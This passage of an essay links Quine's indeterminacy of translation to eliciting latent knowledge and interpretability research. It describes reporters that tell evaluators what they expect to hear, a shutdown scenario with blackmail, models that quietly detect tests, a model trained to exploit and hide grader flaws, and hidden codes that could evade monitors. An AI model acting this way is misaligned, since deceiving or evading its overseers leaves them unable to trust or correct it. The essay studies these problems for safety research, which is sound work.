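The human simulator rarely reports both, because either one is enough to explain the picture. This leaves a pattern in its answers that is unrelated to what happens in the vault, and trainers who know what to look for could penalise it. This is an example of what Dennett called a shallow fact. But a more elaborate reporter could adjust its answers to remove the pattern. Christiano and colleagues thought that a reporter could probably cheat any set of checks in some such way, though they left open whether the strategy would always need little enough computation for training to find it.

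### Any dictionary that makes the answers true

The reporter's training closely resembles Putnam's argument that an ideal theory must be true on some interpretation. The teacher's answers are a set of sentences, and the predictor's network supplies the objects. A reporter that translates is a dictionary from words to parts of the network, and training adjusts the dictionary until the sentences come out true. Training does not require that this dictionary be the intended one. If the training scenes that contain a diamond are exactly the ones that contain an egg, then a dictionary that assigns "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs makes all the answers true.

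A linguist who made such a mistake would eventually meet a speaker who dissented. But in ELK all the feedback comes from humans, so the predictor cannot correct a bad translation.

A single scene with an egg and no diamond refutes the egg dictionary. More evidence eliminates accidental rivals like this, just as it eliminates wrong keys to a cipher. A more troublesome reporter would work out what the teacher would say and then construct a dictionary that makes that answer true, using a new dictionary for each question if necessary. Logicians know how to construct such interpretations. This reporter never says anything false by its own dictionary, but it is no more use to the vault's owner than the human simulator. The trainers could insist on one short dictionary for all questions, but they would then be relying on simplicity again, and the correct dictionary may be long.

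Proxy functions do no harm here, because a reporter that shifted the reference of "diamond", "room" and every other word together would give the same yes or no as the direct translator in every scene, including the ones that fool people. The dangerous reporters agree with the direct translator during training and give different answers later.

Methods that use no human labels have a related weakness. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues examined one such method, in which a simple classifier, called a probe, is trained on a language model's activations to detect the model's knowledge. When they inserted an irrelevant word into the texts, the probe detected the word instead.

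If answers cannot single out the right dictionary, the trainers can also ask for explanations. Experts in interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, could explain first small pieces of the predictor and then larger ones. The trainers would teach the reporter to give the same explanations, so that it could no longer do well while ignoring how the predictor works. But the reporter would inherit the experts' systematic mistakes. The experts would also need a way to tell right explanations from wrong ones, and Christiano and colleagues see how to do this as a core question for interpretability in any case.

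The trainers could also record how each part of the predictor developed. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from earlier ones. Similarly, trainers who know that pictures of cats come next in the training data can watch for a new part of the network that responds to cats, label it, and follow it as the network grows. They would start while the network is still simple enough to understand completely.

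Millikan relied on this kind of history, and Quine's linguist had no such evidence. But later training can change what an existing part does, or reorganise the whole model at once, so a label that was correct early in training may be wrong by the end.

### Borrowings from the philosophers

The philosophers' idea of an interpreter needs some adjustment before it applies to ELK. Lewis's interpreter knew every physical fact about Karl, but someone training a reporter does not know whether the diamond is in the room. If they did, they could write down the correct label. A more realistic interpreter is Alice, an ordinary thinker who wants to know which of Bob's beliefs are true. She can only compare them with her own, so where she is mistaken, she will count a true belief of Bob's as false.

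Alice also has to express both sets of beliefs in the same terms. If Bob says the door is on the left, she needs to know which way he is facing, so "west" would be clearer to both of them. A predictor that has only forecast the view from one camera may have nothing corresponding to "west".

Trainers can test a proposed match by comparing causal relations. If people believe that moving the diamond changes what the camera shows, changing the part of the predictor's internal state that the reporter translates as the diamond should change the forecast. But a good predictor may represent causes more accurately than people do, so trainers should expect some mismatches even when the translation is correct.

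*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses Quine's "gavagai" example to argue that an AI system can speak fluent English without sharing our concepts, and that researchers should align its concepts with ours before trying to align its values. One case is an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs.

The classifier illustrates misunderstanding well, but not Quine's problem, because a photograph of a wolf on grass would expose the mistake, while no photograph distinguishes a rabbit from a rabbit stage. Rane and colleagues conclude that a shared conceptual structure should be the test of mutual understanding. Quine would have asked how anyone could find out that two conceptual structures match without first translating between them. He would have had less trouble with their practical goal of making conversation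 with AI systems work as well as conversation among people.

Another writer on AI alignment cited Quine in an online essay, then removed the passage after a reader objected that indeterminacy, as the essay described it, makes no difference to how anything behaves. The writer replied that the argument showed only that we can never be completely certain an AI system is safe, which was already obvious. The objection seems right about the reference of single words. It is less clearly right about Quine's claim that one manual could translate a sentence as a truth and another could translate it as a falsehood, since people using those manuals might well act differently.

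Dennett's crossword has been used to make a more hopeful argument. People cooperate on an enormous scale through language, although nobody has proved that any two of them mean the same things by their words. Perhaps translation between people and AI systems also needs only to be reliable enough for cooperation.

The reporter must be more reliable when the system searching for plans is more powerful. Suppose it wrongly approves one plan in a million. That would be excellent for an owner who asks about a few plans a day. But if the system considers a billion plans, the reporter will approve about a thousand bad ones, and a search for whatever looks best may well settle on one of them. Human language faces an easier test because its speakers are roughly equal in intelligence, though someone slightly cleverer can often use words to mislead. People also developed their languages by correcting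 one another over many generations, and a network's activations have no such history.

Some questions about the vault might have no right answer. In 1763 nobody knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a vault that year held a lump of jadeite, and the predictor forecast that a chemical process would turn it into nephrite. "Yes, the jade is still there" would be correct in the English of 1763, but the owner might care very much about the difference once somebody explained it. A careful reporter could say yes and add that the answer leaves out a distinction the owner does not yet have. No amount of data about how the owner uses "jade" would reveal a preference the owner has not formed. The comparison with Quine is closer here than for the stolen diamond, although the doubt concerns one word and not a whole language.

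### A theorem about training on answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument about the two reporters into a theorem. They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and the score it receives. The agent's own version of the diagram represents its beliefs. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value that the agent's own diagram makes most probable. For example, a football referee whose decisions rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will make honest decisions that are occasionally wrong.

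Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it makes the best possible decisions however circumstances change. They prove, under some technical conditions, that when the available evidence is enough to settle a question, a sufficiently capable agent's best guess will be correct. Honest answers and true answers are then the same, so developers who reward true answers also reward honest ones.

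But the developers may not know which answers are true. If the evaluator who scores the answers makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, which generalizes the human simulator to evaluators that need not be human.

Their main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. It assumes that the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any agent that performs perfectly in training. It follows that the method may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares two ways to score an answer:

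- U gives 1 if the answer is the most probable one on the evidence, and 0 otherwise.
- Ũ gives 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's verdict, and 0 otherwise.

While the evaluator is always right, the same behaviour earns the highest score under both U and Ũ, so an agent that has learned to maximise Ũ does perfectly in training. Later it meets a case that the evaluator would get wrong, such as code with a fault too subtle for a human engineer to notice. The agent says the code is correct, which scores 1 under Ũ and 0 under U. A training method that favours neither this agent nor one that maximises U cannot guarantee the latter.

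The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. The theorem shows that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, but gives no estimate of how likely this is. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, and Christiano and colleagues considered penalties meant to make the honest solution the easier one to find. The theorem does show that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, even when all the feedback is right. It does not cover feedback based on a network's activations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest researchers try.

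Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's diagram contains the same variables as the true one, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. "Is the diamond in the room?" therefore means the same to the agent and to its developers. Only the scoring rule the agent has learned remains unknown, so the theorem concerns underdetermination and does not address Quine's indeterminacy of translation. They recognise this gap and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. Their definition of honesty does not cover this case, because it requires the agent to assign probabilities to the variable's possible values, and an agent that lacks the variable assigns none.

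## Reading the inside of neural networks, 2024 to 2026

The theorem by Friedl and colleagues covers feedback on what a system does. Researchers who have a copy of the network can also read every activation and every weight (a number that sets the strength of a connection), change any of them, and rerun the network on the same input. Quine's linguist could do none of this. Whether this access leaves only one possible interpretation depends partly on some simple geometry.

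### Turning the activations

Suppose one layer of a network has the activations (1, 0), and the next unit reads them with the weights (2, 3). The unit multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, which gives 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2. Now rotate both pairs by 90 degrees, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). The activations become (0, 1), the weights become (−3, 2), and the output is still −3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. Rotating both pairs by any other angle also gives 2. If we draw each pair as an arrow, the output depends only on the lengths of the arrows and the angle between them, and rotating both together changes neither.

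This resembles a proxy function, but a proxy function changes nothing physical. The rotated network contains different numbers, so anyone who inspects it can tell which version they have. The difficulty returns with a single network, because we can describe its activations along the original axes or rotated ones without losing information. We therefore need a reason to think that one set of axes lines up with things like dogs and diamonds.

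Sometimes the architecture gives a reason to prefer one set of axes. Many networks pass their activations through a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. If the activations are (1, 1), ReLU leaves them unchanged and the weights (2, 3) give 5. If we first turn the activations and weights, the activations become (−1, 1), ReLU changes them to (0, 1), and the turned weights give 2. The turned network no longer gives the same output, so the individual neurons are a special set of axes at this point in the network. Only milder changes preserve the output, such as renumbering the neurons, or doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it.

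In transformers, the networks behind most language models, the neurons within each layer apply a function much like ReLU to one number at a time, which ties their computation to particular axes. Between layers, a running list of numbers called the residual stream carries results forward. The layers read it and add to it by multiplication and addition, so an engineer can rotate the whole list and compensate in the surrounding weights without changing the outputs, with some care over a step that rescales the numbers. Training may still favour certain axes in the residual stream. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, mention unusually large activations that line up with single neurons as indirect evidence for this.

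Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that single neurons are the right units to read. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, suggested that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new figure depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it stands for the ship or for something broader depends partly on which activations the reader counts. Even with a good label for every neuron, we would not know which algorithm the neurons carry out together.

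### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether its usual tests have identifiability, meaning that they single out one explanation. They chose networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

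The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They tested every possible part and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with the neurons that feed it. The circuits allowed an average of 535.8 such readings each, or 45,543 in total.

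It is easy to see how one neuron can have two readings. Suppose a neuron just adds the inputs A and B. To read it as a gate, we choose a threshold and count any activation above it as 1:

| A, B | Activation | Threshold 0.5 ("A or B") | Threshold 1.5 ("A and B") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron is better described as counting than as either gate. Some of the 45,543 readings probably exist only because every reading had to consist of two-valued gates. But this can't explain all of them, because the 85 circuits are different parts of the network however we describe their neurons.

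Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR computes "A or B" and "A and B" and checks that only "A or B" holds. Another computes "A without B" and "B without A" and checks that one of them holds. The usual test is an interchange intervention, in which the researcher runs the network on one input, overwrites the neurons that supposedly hold an intermediate value with their activations on another input, and lets the network finish. The output should match what the algorithm would give after the same swap. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the XOR network. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to place them in the network.

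As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in searches that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in searches that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

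One result does favour Dennett. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly, as we would expect from the cryptographer's maxim. But beyond four gates the fall was no longer significant. A language model is far larger than these networks and also computes far more things, and nobody has measured which difference has the greater effect on the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but they want anyone who believes this to show why.

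They also consider accepting several explanations, as physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which posit different things but predict the same results. This may be enough for someone who only wants to predict and control a network. For those who want a single explanation, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one in their experiments. The tests they examined used complete information about very small networks, so the extra explanations were not due to missing data. This result shows that those tests are too permissive, but not that no better test exists.

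### A perfect fit to an untrained model

Sutter and colleagues studied the case where researchers may also choose how to translate activations into an algorithm's values. The translation is a reversible function, called an alignment map, that re-describes a layer's activations before the interchange test. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task.

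Two of the conditions suggest why. Each layer must keep enough information to recover the whole input, and each layer must have some set of activations that would produce any given output. Roughly, a complicated enough map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and supply activations that make the network give that answer, so the map performs the computation that is attributed to the network. In ELK, a reporter that builds a new dictionary for every question succeeds in a similar way.

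The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that could not do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, ends with "Kristi gave it to", and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and then picks one. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly fitted models of every size before training, when their weights were still random.

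They also followed the largest of these models through training. An eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly from the start, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The fit of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. The linear maps in these experiments only rotate or reflect the activations, as in the 90-degree example, so they can't carry out much of an algorithm themselves.

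The choice of map also affects where in a network an algorithm appears to be. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps recovered the intermediate values easily in the first layer but much less well in the third, while non-linear maps recovered them in every layer.

Testing on new data exposes some contrived maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it fit far worse. But in other experiments the learned maps worked on unseen inputs, so a good result on new data is not enough to show that the network uses the algorithm.

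### Why linear maps?

Requiring linear maps excludes contrived readings such as grue, as Lewis's appeal to naturalness did. The requirement needs a justification, because without one it only reflects what researchers find convenient.

The best available reason to favor linear codes is that the network can use them easily. The next layer begins by multiplying activations by weights and adding the products, so it can pick out a linearly coded value in one step. This is true of how the network computes, whatever language we use to describe it. Lewis wanted a constraint of this sort in his reply to Putnam, but this one does not require any classes of things to be natural in themselves.

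But this justification is incomplete. Networks also compute non-linear functions, and a value that takes several layers to decode may still influence the output. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. They are inclined to read their results as support for linear codes, but say they can't formalize this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes matched the algorithm more accurately than the model performed the task, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task themselves. And because every rotation is linear, requiring maps to be linear doesn't determine which set of axes to use.

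### Do separate networks agree?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as AI models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even across different architectures and kinds of data. If separately trained networks do arrive at the same internal structure, that structure probably isn't an invention of the researchers who interpret it.

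A striking test came from Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. A text-embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and places texts with similar meanings near each other. Jha and colleagues trained a system, vec2vec, to translate embeddings from one model into those of another without ever showing it the same text in both forms. This is radical translation between machines, with only the shape of each cloud of points to go on. Here are their results for translating from one model, Granite, into two others:

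| Target and method | Cosine similarity to the true embedding | Right text ranked first | Average rank of the right text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.2 |
| GTR, optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| GTR, no translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |
| GTE, vec2vec | 0.87 | 95% | 1.2 |
| GTE, optimal transport | 0.85 | 0% | 2,680 |
| GTE, no translation | 0.01 | 0% | 4,089 |

Cosine similarity is 1 for two arrows that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It is a poor guide here because optimal transport, a standard method for matching two sets of points, scores 0.85 on GTE and almost never finds the right text, while vec2vec scores 0.87 and nearly always does. The ranks are much better evidence that vec2vec found the correct match.

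Dennett would have liked this result, because the clouds of embeddings are evidently irregular enough for one match to stand out. If they were perfectly round, any rotation would fit and there would be no way to choose between the rotations. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligned embeddings with linear transformations, so rotating the axes may undo most of the differences between these models.

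However, the models all learned from text that people wrote, and much of it probably overlaps. Their agreement may show that human writing has a stable structure, rather than that the world imposes one set of concepts on anything that models it. ELK is most worrying where an AI system has learned things that people never wrote down, and agreement that comes from shared human text is least reassuring there. A match between two models also doesn't establish what either of them represents. If we reinterpret every representation in one model by a proxy function, we can reinterpret its partners in the other in the same way without weakening the match.

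### A log of beliefs

In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a more ambitious goal, propositional interpretability, which is explaining an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a door is locked or wanting it to be open. His guiding aim is "thought logging", a running record that translates a system's internal processes into such attitudes.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, uses Quine's argument to challenge the aim of logging an AI system's beliefs and desires. On an interpretivist view like Davidson's, a system's beliefs are the ones it has under the interpretation that makes best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires make equally good sense of the system, there is no uniquely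 correct log, and what gets recorded depends on the interpreter's earlier choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up the interpretivist view or find stricter constraints on interpretation and justify them.

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a Claude model learns that an engineer is about to have it shut down and that he is having an affair. If Claude does not blackmail him, it may believe that the situation is real and want to do right, or it may believe that this is a test and want to pass. Either combination of belief and desire would explain its restraint, but they give different reasons to trust the model outside a test.

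The choice between this pair is only underdetermined, because the model's behaviour in other situations could settle it. The abstract raises the possibility of rivals that survive every constraint, but gives no example. Quine's 1960 argument didn't give one either. Someone who agrees with Millikan that the history of a mechanism's design fixes what it represents can also reject the interpretivist starting point. But a developer has to decide whether to release a model before all the evidence is in, so ordinary underdetermination is already a problem.

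### Putting activations into words

Several recent tools produce something like entries for a thought log. *LatentQA* (Pan et al., 2024) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) extended the training to more varied tasks, including predicting text near the point where the activations came from. In one demonstration, a model had learned to give hints about the secret word "tree" without saying it. The oracle named both the word and the goal of the game from that model's activations.

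Researchers test an oracle on questions whose answers they already know. This catches oracles that ignore the activations, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a failure this test can miss. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, as any reader could. It would then score well without revealing how the model interpreted the text. The human simulator in ELK poses much the same danger.

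*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that can be trained without known answers. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer V, turns an activation h into a short English description. The other, the reconstructor R, predicts h from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between h and R(V(h)). Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that the method is indirect because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, and so nobody can check a description directly.

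The score is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructor recovers, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Before the main training, the two copies learn from another Claude model's summaries of the text, which raises the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. By the end of training, it is between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score excludes descriptions that have nothing to do with the activation, but it cannot exclude a private code. Let g be any reversible way of rewriting descriptions, such as swapping "dog" and "cat" throughout. If the verbalizer writes g(V(h)) and the reconstructor undoes g before reconstructing h, the result is still R(V(h)) and the score is the same. A proxy function goes undetected in a language in the same way. The problem is also practical, since some early runs that skipped the summaries drifted into garbled text while their scores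 went up.

The descriptions stay in ordinary English mostly because of where the training starts, along with a penalty for straying too far from that starting point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French before reconstruction. The scores fell only slightly, which counts against any code that relies on exact wording or order. Paraphrasing might not reveal a thorough swap of meanings, so they needed a test that connects the descriptions to what the model does.

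Researchers tested the descriptions by editing them and feeding the changes back into the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and adjusted related words to match. They then converted the old and new descriptions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the most common endings became "mouse" and "house", although the method worked only about half the time. In another test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, although the edit did not tell it to. These results are hard to explain if the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions,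 uses words in a quite different sense from ours.

The tools also produce false claims about the input. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Such errors remained common throughout training, though they were usually close to the right subject. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred over several neighbouring words. Activation oracles produce false claims too, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

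In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing suggesting that it suspected a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that they cannot compare this with the model's true belief because nobody can observe it, so they changed things that ought to affect the belief. The descriptions mentioned a test more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and rewriting an evaluation to look realistic usually made such mentions less frequent. Adding or subtracting an activation pattern associated with being tested also changed their frequency in the expected direction.

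On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed this hidden awareness, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced it. The experiments rule out the possibility that the verbalizer mentions tests at random. They do less to distinguish the model's believing that it is being tested from its registering that the text looks like a test, since all three changes should affect both.

The most convincing results come from cases where an interpretation can be checked against independent evidence. When an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a question in English, descriptions of its activations suggested that it represented the user as a Russian speaker. Researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Anthropic also trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that graded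 its answers, and to hide this. Automated investigators that could read descriptions of the model's activations identified the motive without seeing any of its training data.

Simpler tools can express less, but they are also less able to produce made-up explanations. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present as a preliminary result in *Circuits Updates*, reads out words from each layer through a single linear map. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier lenses. It cannot write a paragraph describing a suspicious scenario, which also means it cannot make up a story about one.

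By December 2026, the Anthropic team behind much of this work had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining a network's mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards safety work that should be useful within 18 months. The team judges that methods that inspect activations directly can already help find problems that reading the model's output might miss, but are not yet reliable enough as a primary line of defence. It wants better methods soon because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning will miss more.
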